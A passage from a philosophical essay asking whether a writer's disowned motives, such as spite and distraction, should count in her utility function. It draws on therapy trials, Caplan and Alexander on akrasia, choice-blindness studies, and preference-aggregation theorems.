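A want can count even if the person doesn't like what it gets her, as long as she endorses the want. A woman may want her doctor to tell her the whole truth about her illness because she thinks it is worth knowing, even though she knows she will hate hearing it. The writer's urge is the hardest to justify including because she neither approves of the urge nor likes what it gets her.

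We don't know how many wants are like this. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes the separation of wanting from liking as a departure from the norm that often involves artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. If that is right, the writer's pull toward her videos is still fair evidence that she enjoys them. Dopamine's role in producing a want also doesn't by itself discredit the want. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation, which can make food hold a person's attention so strongly that she can hardly resist it. Food still belongs in a starving person's utility function, even though dopamine makes her want it so much.

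### What the therapy trials show

People who think every part deserves consideration sometimes cite Internal Family Systems, a therapy based on the idea that no part is bad. If clients recover when they pay attention to their cravings and grudges, perhaps those parts were directed at something worthwhile. Researchers have run several controlled trials of the therapy, all fairly small.

Shadick, Augusto and colleagues (2013) gave 39 people with rheumatoid arthritis a nine-month programme based on the therapy and sent 40 others information about their illness by post. A year after the programme ended, the researchers still found less joint pain, more self-compassion and a 3.2-point drop in depressive symptoms among those who had taken part in it. But the comparison group received only information, so nine months of attention from a therapist and fellow patients might explain much of the difference.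 Schwartz, who founded the therapy, co-wrote the paper.

Later trials used more demanding comparisons. *The Efficacy of Internal Family Systems Therapy in the Treatment of Depression* (2017), a pilot study of 37 college women, compared Internal Family Systems (IFS) with an established treatment, either cognitive behavioural therapy or interpersonal therapy. Both groups became less depressed, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. A summary by the IFS Institute, which promotes the therapy and trains practitioners, gives group sizes of 17 and 15. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real advantage on either side.

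The most recent of these trials concerned post-traumatic stress disorder. *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) assigned 30 patients to the therapy and 30 to a programme of nature-based stress reduction. Each programme had sixteen weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Symptoms improved significantly in both programmes, again with no significant difference between them. Patients in the Internal Family Systems groups attended more sessions and were more satisfied.

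According to the registry entry reproduced on Syfrah, the researchers chose the nature programme as an "attention placebo", which offered similar time and company without the technique being tested. So the result gives no evidence that talking to parts relieved symptoms more than the time and company did. It doesn't rule out an extra benefit, because a trial with 30 people in each group has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call moderate. The IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone* reports that its non-profit partner funded the trial but that the researchers worked independently.

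Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*, looked for what might be helping patients in the same group programme. They enrolled 30 patients, and 24 completed the study. Patients whose self-compassion and ability to step back from their thoughts increased more tended to see their symptoms fall more. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about cause, because they had no comparison group and measured all these changes over the same period. But if self-compassion is what helps, a treatment that increased it without mentioning parts might work as well.

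Critics worry that use of the therapy has spread well beyond what this evidence supports. An article from the Society for Psychotherapy counted 45,764 therapists who mentioned using the method on one directory in April 2024, and reported anecdotally that colleagues were using it for problems no trial had covered. In *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy*, McAllen (2025) describes telling Schwartz that she was sceptical. He asked her to focus on the scepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session. The method is hard to test by talking to its practitioners, because they can treat doubts about it as one more part to explore. In a Vox column excerpted in DB Recovery Resources' *Internal Family Systems therapy* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel and the psychiatrist Carl Erik Fisher discuss how the therapy might help clients but also harm them epistemically,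 that is, in what they come to believe.

Even much better results would not show that the parts' aims have value. A child afraid of a monster under the bed may sleep well once her father has listened to her and looked, even though there was no monster. One of Ally and colleagues' patients reported once hating some parts but now seeing that "there's a reason for all of these parts". That kind of reason explains why a part exists, but it doesn't by itself justify giving the part what it wants.

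The trials also don't measure whether the parts got what they wanted. Suppose the writer went through the therapy and her spite faded once she had attended to her old humiliation. Her symptoms would improve and her rival would be unharmed. If her spite's aim mattered in itself, its failure would be a harm done by the treatment, yet no therapist would record it as one. The trials measure how listening helps the client, and it could help her a lot even if every motive she listened to had no wants of its own.

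### Whether a part could have interests of its own

The benefit discussed so far has been to the writer. A part of her might also matter for its own sake, if things could go well or badly for the part itself.

On the more ordinary view, her spite is a feature of her, like a bad knee, and has no interests of its own to protect. Frustrating it matters only insofar as doing so affects her, and a pill that removed it would wrong nobody. Those who count only endorsed motives and those who count every motive can both accept this view, though they would still disagree about whether getting revenge is good for her.

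If the writer's spite were a subject with experiences of its own, the pill would destroy someone. Her disapproval would not cancel the spite's claims, just as disliking a neighbour doesn't cancel the neighbour's. A friend acting for her might have to consider its interests separately. It might have a claim not to suffer, but it would not be entitled to the attack, because having interests doesn't give anyone a right to hurt people.

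If the writer's spite is a separate agent with its own wants, the case for including it in her utility function is weaker. Those wants belong in the spite's own function, and what the writer values remains a separate question. A landlady may owe her lodgers a great deal, but she doesn't come to value what they want just because they live in her house. Adding the spite's wants to the writer's function as well might also count them twice.

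There is little sign that an ordinary motive is a subject of experience. In the post Hanson was responding to, Alexander dismissed the unconscious partly because it has no conscious experience. The cocaine users pressed a button without knowing which one they favoured, which suggests that a motive can work without anyone feeling it, though they would have behaved the same way if something in them had felt the motive but couldn't speak. Another of Alexander's readers objected that there is no single unconscious mind, only many processes that may be conscious at one moment and not at another. Annoyance with a friend, for example, can lie dormant for a week and then fill a person's thoughts. It would be strange to describe this as a small annoyed being waking up, rather than as the person becoming annoyed again.

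Robinson and Berridge's account of compulsion fits this simpler description, because it does not treat a craving as a second chooser who overpowers the person. They think addiction distorts how she chooses, so that she may resist the drug many times and then choose it. Aristotle, by contrast, compared compulsion to a wind that carries a man off while he contributes nothing.

The strongest candidates for separate subjects within one person are the alternate identities of people with dissociative identity disorder. A reader raised them as an objection to Alexander, who answered that, if the disorder is real, stable preferences might be one of the things that distinguish these patients from everyone else. Someone could accept that two identities in one patient each have interests but deny that a craving has any.

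Internal Family Systems makes a bolder claim about ordinary minds. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?* describes clients as supposed to discover their parts rather than invent them, and to learn whether a part accepts a bargain rather than decide for it. But a part's answer can surprise the client without coming from someone else, just as characters in dreams can surprise the dreamer.

### Findings that would matter

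Some of this could be tested by having therapists with different theories work separately with the same client. If they kept finding the same parts with the same aims, it would be harder to argue that the method produced them. If the parts changed with the therapist, they would look more like a useful way of talking. If a part could reliably report memories or perceptions that the client could not, that would be some evidence that it had a separate point of view, though not proof that it had experiences.

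A larger trial could compare Internal Family Systems with a therapy that encouraged the same self-compassion without mentioning parts. If Internal Family Systems did clearly better, that would suggest that its picture of the mind contributes to the benefit. But the writer could not use that result to decide whether to give her spite any weight.

For particular motives, it would be more useful to study what happens when people get what they want. Researchers could ask people with grudges how much they expect to enjoy their revenge, then ask afterwards how much they did. If people regularly got little pleasure from revenge, grudges would look more like the urge to reopen the rival's page, and Heathwood would have less reason to think that satisfying them does people good. If people enjoyed it as much as they had expected, his case would be stronger. But that finding wouldn't sway Watson's abstinent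 man, who blames the devil for his sexual desires even though he never doubted that sex was pleasant.

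## Whether reflection is a reliable judge

Watson's abstinent man disowns his sexual desires because he thinks they are the devil's work, and anyone who doesn't believe in the devil will think he is wrong to disown them. If endorsement decides what a person values, then her values depend on how she judges her own motives, and that judgment may be unreliable. She may say she rejects a motive just to look good. She may be sincere but wrong about what moves her. Or she may understand her motives well but judge them by a standard that she picked up from other people or that an illness has distorted.

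### The drinker who says he wants to stop

The economist Bryan Caplan suspects that much talk about failures of self-control is for show. In a 2007 Econlib post, he imagines a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Even if the man sincerely prefers alcohol to his family, he probably won't admit it. People feel some pity for a drunk who calls himself a fool and are appalled by one who says he likes whiskey better than his children, and either man can go on drinking. Caplan's 2014 Econlib post draws on the large psychological literature on social desirability bias, the tendency to answer questions in ways that other people will approve of.

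In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) describes alcoholism as an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods. He later guessed in an Econlib post (2018) that perhaps 95% of alcoholics value drink more than their families. If he is right, their utility functions should give alcohol a high score, and we can learn little from their regrets except what their listeners want to hear.

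Caplan saw a chance to test this when academics at Yale were about to launch stickK, a company that lets people sign a contract to forfeit money if they miss a goal, such as losing weight. He predicted that it would stay small because he thought most drinkers and overweight people don't want to change. When he returned to the subject for Econlib (2014), the company claimed about $17 million in stakes and 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked. Roughly 340 pack-a-day smokers would smoke that many cigarettes in a year, and Caplan called the result an abject failure by national standards.

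But people can refuse such a contract and still want to change. As one of Caplan's readers pointed out, the contract offers nothing except a possible loss. Suppose a smoker thinks she has a 20% chance of quitting on her own and a 40% chance if she stakes $500. She would lose the money 60% of the time, so the contract costs her $300 on average and adds 20 percentage points to her chances. Signing makes sense only if quitting is worth more than $1,500 to her. Another reader mentioned Weight Watchers, a large international company whose members weigh themselves in front of one another. Its size suggests that many people will accept some embarrassment to control what they eat.

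### Two theories of the same facts

Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) calls Caplan's account the Cynic's Theory of akrasia and the ordinary account the Naive Theory. Alexander says that when he procrastinates, he never has a secret preference for browsing the internet and a plan to fool everyone into thinking he would rather study. He has tried anti-procrastination techniques without telling anyone. Dieters don't usually bring out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, and they feel guilty if they do.

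A cynic can reply that the drinker has fooled himself as well, since a person who believes his own excuses is more convincing. Alexander accepts this, but notes that the two theories then describe the same facts. In both, the conscious mind determines what the drinker says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. Something is hijacking his actions in the Naive Theory and his thoughts in the Cynic's Theory, but the theories differ only over which preference to call real and sympathise with.

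Alexander's argument works for a drinker who believes what he says, but not for one who is lying. A man who pours his whiskey away when nobody is home probably wants to quit, while a man who talks about quitting only when his wife is listening may not. How many drinkers resemble each man is a factual question, and Caplan's figure of 95% could be badly wrong.

Caplan seems to allow for sincere regret. In *The Depression Preference*, he says that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. He calls this wish a meta-preference and denies that it changes what they prefer. He compares them to people with the gene that makes cilantro taste bad, who didn't choose the gene but really do prefer not to eat cilantro. He concludes that "you still are the preferences you really have." But social desirability bias doesn't explain the regret of drinkers who would press the button. The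 dispute then becomes the old one about whether a wish to lose a craving has any authority over the craving.

Caplan's other argument, in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, is that if a gun to the head would make an alcoholic stop drinking, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replies with the case of Alice, who has looked forward to her child's wedding for years and gets a terrible migraine just before it. Her wish to attend has a strength of 100 and her wish to stay in her room 200, so she misses the wedding and is miserable about it. She would have gone if someone had threatened to shoot her, because her fear of death has a strength of 9,999. Her response to the threat would show that she was able to go, but not that she valued a dark room more than the wedding.

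### Reasons to trust the conscious mind

In 2009, Alexander sided with the conscious mind because he thought that it, unlike the unconscious mind, was potentially rational, was informed by morality and had experiences. The last of these reasons doesn't favor either of the drinker's two wants over the other. He feels his craving at least as vividly as his remorse, so if felt wants deserve sympathy, both do.

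Morality is a better reason when the person's morals are good, but Huckleberry Finn's conscience told him to send Jim back to slavery. Alexander's example is a wealthy liberal who belongs to environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but keeps her gas-guzzling car and is usually too lazy to sort her rubbish. She may sincerely want everyone to pay for conservation without wanting to make sacrifices by herself, though a cynic would say that she doesn't really care about the environment. Her behaviour at home is weak evidence against her opinion about taxes.

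That leaves rationality, which seems to be the best of the three reasons. A person has to think about her craving to take next year into account or to notice that the craving rests on a false belief. But Alexander cites a comparison, which Hanson also makes, between the conscious mind and public relations. If it is right, a person may consciously endorse motives because they sound good. Whether conscious reasoning deserves trust depends on how well it works in practice, and psychologists have some evidence about that.

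### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. Each person judged fifteen pairs, and after six of the choices the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Three of these times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including those who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to 26% at most. People noticed somewhat more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but no more often when the two faces were less alike.

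Most people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong photograph. For example, a person who had picked a blonde might praise the woman's dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the woman's smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held wasn't smiling. Raters who didn't know which explanations were which found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices.

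So a person can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with her choice. If the writer says she endorses her ambition because she loves good prose, she may have made that reason up on the spot. But the experiment tests how people explain a small choice, not whether they approve of a lasting motive. Someone who prefers one stranger's face after two seconds may have no settled view to misreport. The writer has been fighting her spite for months, and she would surely notice if someone assumed she approved of it.

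Later studies found the effect with other kinds of choice, but the proportion of people who notice varies a lot. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), 88 people caught 40.5% of 264 swaps, and they caught the third swap more often than the first. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), adolescents caught about 10% of swaps at the time, whether or not the choice was personally relevant. When the researchers asked afterwards, the figure rose above 50%.

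Some of those adolescents may have claimed with hindsight to have noticed the swap, but others had probably noticed and kept quiet. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Pupil measurements also suggest that some people notice without saying so, since people's pupils widened on swapped trials even when they reported nothing. People may therefore know their own choices better than their reports indicate, but be less candid about them. Anyone who noticed the swap and explained the choice anyway was inventing reasons to avoid an awkward moment, which is close to what Caplan suspects the drinker of doing.

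Secretly swapping the option a person chose for the one she rejected can also affect what she likes. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier findings that people come to prefer the rejected option within seconds of believing they chose it. Endorsement might sometimes work like this, with a person approving of a motive because she thinks she has already sided with it. But a change in preference within seconds doesn't show that lasting commitments begin this way.

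### Posters and true selves

Thinking about one's reasons can make a choice worse. In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students chose a poster to take home from a set that included reproductions of well-known paintings and humorous posters. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. These students chose the humorous posters more often than the rest, and were less satisfied on average when the researchers telephoned a few weeks later. Wilson's explanation is that people find some reasons easier to put into words than others, adopt the attitude that fits the reasons they can state, and later return to their original feelings.

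The experiment is evidence against one kind of reflection, listing reasons for a taste. It doesn't support acting on disowned motives, because the students who wrote nothing were not giving in to an urge they rejected. The students' own later opinion was also the measure of a bad choice, so the experiment compares one judgement with another. In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden reported that people who chose a poster after a distracting task were happier with it weeks later than people who had deliberated. They attributed this to unconscious thought, but a large 2015 replication of a related task found no such advantage. These studies provide little evidence that people would do better by not reflecting.

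The 2014 research by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, which included the man whose principles condemned his attraction to other men, raises a different doubt about reflection. Participants who read about a person whose behaviour had changed were more likely to say that the person's true self had emerged if they thought the change was for the better. This happened whether the behaviour came from a feeling or a belief. Later work found the same tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of humanity.

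These participants were judging other people, so the results don't show how people judge their own motives. They do cast doubt on some intuitions that philosophers rely on. Most readers agree that the unwilling addict's craving is not truly his, but they may agree because they think addiction is bad. An unwilling benefactor, who despises her own generosity and fights it but always ends up giving, has the same conflict as the addict. Many people would hesitate to call her generosity foreign to her, but anyone who thinks only endorsed motives count has to say that it is.

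### When the endorsed value is the problem

A person can endorse a motive that comes from an illness. Tony Hope, Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia nervosa about the illness and its treatment. Some of the women said that being thin mattered more to them than almost anything else, and for a few it seemed to matter more than staying alive. Many could still understand the facts about their treatment and reason well about them. A utility function built from what such a patient endorses would include her wish to be thin but not her hunger.

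The interviews do not all support this conclusion. Many of the women described the anorexia as something separate from their real selves that had taken them over. Others thought of it as part of who they were, or couldn't tell. For those who disowned the illness, endorsement gives the right answer. But therapists often encourage patients to talk about anorexia as a separate thing, so some of the women may have learned this description during treatment.

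Scrupulosity is a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which a person constantly fears that she has sinned or done wrong. She may repeat a prayer for hours because her attention wandered. Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, later described the scruples he suffered in 1522, when he confessed the same sins again and again. His confessor told him to confess only those that were very clear to him, but this didn't help, because they all seemed very clear. He trusted his conscience to judge the rest of him, although it was the part that most needed correcting.

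Social pressure can have a similar effect without any illness. Caplan bets that in the intolerant world of 1960, most gay people would have pressed a button that made them straight. Alexander, in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, describes a very religious man from the 1950s who wants to marry a woman and raise a family but feels strong urges to have sex with men. If we count only what these people endorsed, their attraction was not part of what they valued. Caplan's view looks better here than it did for the drinker, because he says the attraction was a real preference regardless of whether they wanted it.

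It matters why someone would press the button. A man who only wanted to keep his job and stay out of prison might see nothing wrong with his attraction, and he would not press it if the threats stopped. Another might press it because he had come to believe his desires were disgusting. Some writers call it preference inversion when pressure against a desire leads people to profess, and eventually feel, the opposite preference. One sign of it is disapproval that outlasts its supposed reason. Someone whose church taught her to save sex for marriage may still find it dirty after the wedding.

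A person can learn something true under pressure. Parents who stop a child from living on sweets know more about sweets than the child does, and people who warn against heroin have often seen what it does. The writer learned to dislike spite from her parents, but that is no reason to think she is wrong about it. It would be more worrying if the only reason she could give were that her parents would be angry.

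### When the disowned motive is the symptom

In most other cases of obsessive-compulsive disorder, the person's judgement is sound and the urge she rejects is the problem. In 2009, one of Alexander's readers described a mild form he had at school. If he cracked one knuckle, he had to crack the others, and if one cracked badly, he had to do them all again, until he had cracked each finger sixteen times. He thought this was ridiculous and eventually broke the habit by ignoring the urge. Another reader had to touch a red dish when leaving by the back door, for fear that their mother would die otherwise, even though they knew the dish made no difference.

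A third reader tried to defend Caplan by suggesting that such people have an unusually strong preference for certainty. Most of us are content with 100 to 1 odds that our hands are clean, whereas a compulsive washer wants a million to 1. Others replied that this doesn't explain someone who must lock a door exactly nine times and would be distressed by eleven. Someone also cited research in which repeated checking made people trust their memories less, which would mean that checking undermines the certainty it was meant to provide.

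| Case | What the person endorses | What the person disowns | Where the trouble seems to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive washing | Leaving the sink | The urge to wash again | The disowned urge |
| Anorexia, for some patients | Being thin | Hunger | The endorsed value |
| Scrupulosity | Confessing once more | The wish to stop | The endorsed value |
| A gay man ashamed of his attraction | Being straight | Attraction to men | The endorsed value |

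The last column reflects a judgement, and Caplan would ask who is entitled to make it. He follows the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who argued that a diagnosis of mental illness is usually a moral verdict in medical language. Caplan says that if nuns had a distinctive brain chemistry, we would not infer that being a nun is an illness. Someone could similarly ask why we admire a saint for fasting but consider a patient who fasts in need of treatment.

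Some differences don't depend on whether we approve of fasting. An anorexic patient who reaches her target weight often sets a lower one, and starvation itself can make thinking narrower and more rigid. The relief Ignatius got from confession never lasted. These signs justify some suspicion of the endorsed value, but they don't prove illness. The writer will probably want to write another book as soon as she finishes this one, and that wouldn't make her ambition a symptom.

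### How reflection finds its own mistakes

A defender of endorsement can reply that we know about all these faults only because people reflected on them. Johansson's team compared what people said with the photographs they had chosen. Ignatius thought about how his scruples had arisen, decided to stop confessing old sins, and said he was free of the scruples from that day. Gay people who overcame their shame often did so by asking what was supposed to be wrong with them.

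A good argument against relying on urges instead of reflection is that interpreting an urge requires reflection. A patient whose wish to be thin has gone too far can learn this from her hunger only by noticing that she is hungry and considering what it means.

The reply doesn't show that any particular person will correct her own mistakes. The experimenters could detect the false explanations because they knew about the card trick, and the participants didn't. Some errors also lead a person to reject the thoughts that would correct them. A scrupulous person may treat the thought that she has confessed enough as a temptation and confess that too, when accepting it could cure her. A version of her with better information and less fear might see this, but the actual person has to decide what to do now, without those advantages.

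Reflection also needs evidence, which often comes from the motives a person disowns. The religious man's attraction is evidence that marriage to a woman would make him unhappy. Huck's pity was evidence about Jim that Huck's principles left out. A person who dismisses every such motive as noise loses the best chance of finding out that their reflective judgment is wrong. So even someone who gives disowned motives no weight in the utility function has a reason to consider them before deciding what goes into it.

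Looking back doesn't always settle the matter either. A woman who has recovered from anorexia may be horrified by what she used to value, but if she relapses, she may be just as horrified by her recovery. Her judgement after recovery deserves more trust if she made it while well fed and can remember what the illness was like. We can say this because of what we know about starvation, and it would be true even if more people relapsed than recovered.

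### What evidence would help

Researchers could test Caplan's claim about drinkers with a real version of his button. They could offer people who say they want to stop drinking a free, private and safe treatment that removed the craving for alcohol, and count how many took it. If nearly all did, his figure of 95% would no longer support the view that their regret is a pretence. Existing drugs such as naltrexone make a poor test, because they only reduce the craving and people may refuse them for other reasons.

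Researchers could test choice blindness with commitments that people have held for years, and pay participants for every swap they report. That would show how much of the effect comes from politeness and how much from having no firm view. Researchers could also check whether people still endorse a swapped commitment months later.

Researchers could test how well endorsements last by asking people which of their motives they reject, then asking again after several years, in different moods and away from the people who had influenced them. If the verdicts people reach calmly and in private proved much more stable than those they reach in fear or in company, we would know which to trust more. Studies of anorexia could measure how many patients keep the same values once they have regained weight and stayed well for several years.

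Heathwood could accept every finding about stability without changing his view of what is good for people. But the findings would matter to anyone who already gives endorsement some authority and wants to know when to rely on it.

By these standards, the writer's rejection of her spite looks fairly trustworthy. She has rejected it for months, even in private, and she can say what is wrong with hurting her rival. She should be less sure of her guilt about the videos. If she feels it even on a free Sunday, and can say only that her parents disapproved of idleness, it may be a worse guide than her wish to rest.

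## Whether the wants of the parts can be combined

Suppose the writer trusts her verdicts on her motives and wants to turn them into a utility function. She gives ambition a weight of 1, distraction 0.5 and spite 0. Writing then scores 1.0, scrolling 0.7 and the attack 0.2, so writing comes first. But a single motive's utility function fixes only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If she doubles every number in the distraction row, the new numbers still describe the same motive, but scrolling now scores 1.2 and ranks above writing.

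The number of motives is arbitrary too, because she can describe the same state of mind with one word or two. What she calls distraction might be boredom with the chapter plus curiosity about the videos. If each has the utilities that distraction had, and each gets a weight of 0.5, scrolling again scores 1.2, even though her feelings haven't changed.

Neither change gives her spite any weight, because any multiple of zero is zero. Leaving a motive out entirely avoids the problem of comparing it with the others. But anyone who keeps two motives has to compare them, even if she endorses both, and people who want every motive in the function have the most comparisons to make.

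### Looking for a common scale

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses this problem for people whose values change over time. He wants to combine the utilities of a person's earlier and later selves, but the options he considers also apply to motives. Lining up two scales requires matching two points on one with two points on the other, as the freezing and boiling points of water link Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero-one rule sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. The writer's table already follows this rule, since every row runs from 0 to 1.

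Pettigrew rejects the rule because of people like Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying ways for life to go. Each new horror becomes his worst outcome and scores 0, which raises the scores of everything above it. His utility for lemon ice cream rises, though the ice cream is no better for him than before.

The writer's table can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose she hears about a party in another city that she can't get to. It appeals to her urge for distraction twice as much as the videos do and has no value for her other motives. The party now gets the 1 in the distraction row, so scrolling drops to 0.5 and the attack to 0.2. If all three motives count equally, writing and scrolling both total 1.0 and the attack totals 1.2, so adding a party she can't attend has moved the attack into first place.

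She could apply the rule only to the options she really has. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defends relative utilitarianism, which scales each utility function to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, and it lets the result depend on which options are available. That would exclude the party in another city. But if the party were next door, it would be available, and the attack would rank first again, although the party would score only 1.0.

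Another possibility is to find something that two selves value equally. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who may join the police and would then value conformity more. She might say that her preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla hasn't changed, but a complete outcome includes her job as well as her ice cream, and she would value every such outcome differently. Only the difference in value between the two flavours stays the same, which gives the two scales a common unit but not a common zero.

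A common unit is enough for comparing the writer's three options, because adding a constant to one row raises every total by the same amount. It isn't enough when the options would leave her with different motives. If one option is a pill that removes her spite, adding 10 to the spite row raises only the total for refusing the pill, because she would have no spite to count if she took it.

Aneri could also compare people directly by imagining herself in their place, a method that Pettigrew takes from Harsanyi. She asks whether she would rather be her friend Ben with one outcome or her friend Camille with another. Pettigrew doubts that someone without children can do this accurately for the parent she might become. To compare her motives this way, the writer would have to imagine being her own spite, which she can't do if her spite has no experiences. She can more easily ask how many evenings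 of videos she would give up for an evening of good work. Her answer would give her a scale, but it would rest on her own judgement of what the motives are worth, so she could not use it to count every motive without consulting her opinion of them.

The number of parts raises a similar problem. If boredom and curiosity share distraction's weight, with 0.25 each, scrolling stays at 0.7. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove more generally that, in their theory of how subagents combine, splitting a part changes nothing as long as the new parts add up to the old one and divide its weight between them. But they also prove that any agent in the theory can be split into any number of distinct parts. The rule for sharing weights therefore needs a starting list of parts, which the mathematics doesn't supply.

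Her behaviour may not supply it either. In many economic models, several selves jointly determine what a person chooses. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that researchers typically can't test such a model without limiting the number of selves, even if they know exactly how the selves combine. With enough selves, the model can fit almost any pattern of choices.

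### What Harsanyi's theorem requires

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He had a society in mind, but the members need not be people for the mathematics to hold. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) applies a related theorem to someone choosing dinner after a doctor has warned him about his blood pressure and blood sugar. He can rank the dishes separately by taste, salt and sugar, but he needs one ranking that takes account of all three.

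For the writer, the assumptions are that each motive's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that her overall preferences do too, and that she is indifferent between two gambles whenever every motive is. If *A*, *D* and *S* are the utilities of ambition, distraction and spite, her overall utility for an option *x* must then be

U(*x*) = *aA*(*x*) + *dD*(*x*) + *sS*(*x*) + *c*

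for some constants *a*, *d*, *s* and *c*. The last assumption means that her overall utility can depend only on how well an option does by each motive. Now take an even gamble between two options. Its expected utility for each motive is the average of the two options' utilities, and so is its expected utility for her overall. A function whose output averages whenever its inputs average is a weighted sum plus a constant.

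The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that comparisons between the members enter through the weights. If we double the scale of *D* and halve its weight *d*, we get the same function, so "a weight of 0.5" means nothing until someone has chosen the scale.

The theorem also permits a weight of zero, or even a negative one. To guarantee that spite gets a positive weight, we need a stronger assumption, that the writer prefers an option whenever one motive favours it and no other motive counts against it. Suppose two evenings of writing are exactly alike, except that during one of them her rival trips on a stage, which makes no difference to her ambition or her urge for distraction. The stronger assumption implies that she prefers the evening when her rival trips. Someone who thinks only endorsed motives count will deny that this assumption is true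 of her, while someone who thinks every motive counts will accept it, so the theorem can't settle whether her spite belongs in the function. The diner's case doesn't raise this difficulty, since he presumably accepts that taste, salt and sugar all matter.

### Voting and circular choices

If nobody can compare the strengths of the writer's motives, perhaps the order in which each ranks the options will do. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. He showed that no such rule can meet three conditions together:

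- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No single member's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting is a reasonable rule for combining motives, but it can fail to rank the options. In the writer's table, ambition ranks writing first, then scrolling, then the attack. Distraction prefers scrolling, then the attack, then writing, and spite prefers the attack, then scrolling, then writing. If each motive has one vote, scrolling comes first, the attack second and writing last. But suppose a finished book would annoy her rival, so that spite prefers writing to scrolling. Writing now beats scrolling, scrolling beats the attack, and the attack beats writing, each by two votes to one, so whatever she does, a majority of her motives would prefer something else.

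The mathematician Kenneth May reported in 1954 that real people can choose in circles like this. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Each partner ranked first in one of intelligence, looks and wealth, second in another and third in the remaining one. Seventeen students made circular choices, all in the same direction. A student who always picks the partner who is better in two of the three respects will choose this way.

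May had designed the candidates to produce this result, and most students still avoided it. But the experiment suggests that some people combine their own criteria by something like a majority vote. It also shows that the difficulty doesn't come from disowned motives, since the students presumably had nothing against caring about intelligence, looks or money.

Arrow's conditions are less compelling for one person than for a country. A citizen whose vote never matters has a complaint, but it isn't obvious that anyone has been wronged if the writer always lets her ambition decide. She may also know how strong her preferences are, not just their order. For example, she may know that she strongly wants to write and only slightly prefers scrolling to the attack. The zero-one rule uses this information, but it breaks the second condition, because the party changed how scrolling ranked against the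 attack.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem, the parties choose the outcome with the highest product of gains. Each party's gain is how much better the outcome is for it than failing to agree would be. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, has developed a related approach called geometric rationality, which uses geometric averages in places where the standard theory uses ordinary ones.

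If failing to agree would be as bad for each motive as its worst option, the zeros in the table do not need to change, and the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Write | Scroll | Post an attack | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Scrolls |
| Sum, weights 1, 0.5 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Writes |
| Majority vote (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | Scrolls |
| Product, equal weights | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | Scrolls |
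| Unanimous consent | – | – | – | Stays with whatever she is doing |

The product solves the problem of scale. If we double the distraction row, all the products double and their order stays the same. But an option scores zero if it is worst for any motive, which rules out both writing and the attack. Lowering a motive's weight doesn't help, because the weighted version uses the weights as powers, and zero to any positive power is still zero. Her spite could have a weight of 0.01 and still rule out writing. If she excludes spite completely and gives distraction a weight of 0.5, writing still scores 0 because it is worst for distraction, and scrolling wins with 0.2.

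The result also depends on what would happen without an agreement. Suppose she would lie awake all night. For distraction and spite, this is one unit worse than writing, and for ambition it is as bad as the attack. We then add 1 to every score in the distraction and spite rows. Writing scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, scrolling scores 0.2 × 2 × 1.3 = 0.52 and the attack still scores 0, so now she should write. If we also split distraction into boredom and curiosity and count both fully, scrolling rises to 1.04 and overtakes writing again. Changing the scale used for a motive doesn't affect which option has the highest product, but changing how we divide her motives can.

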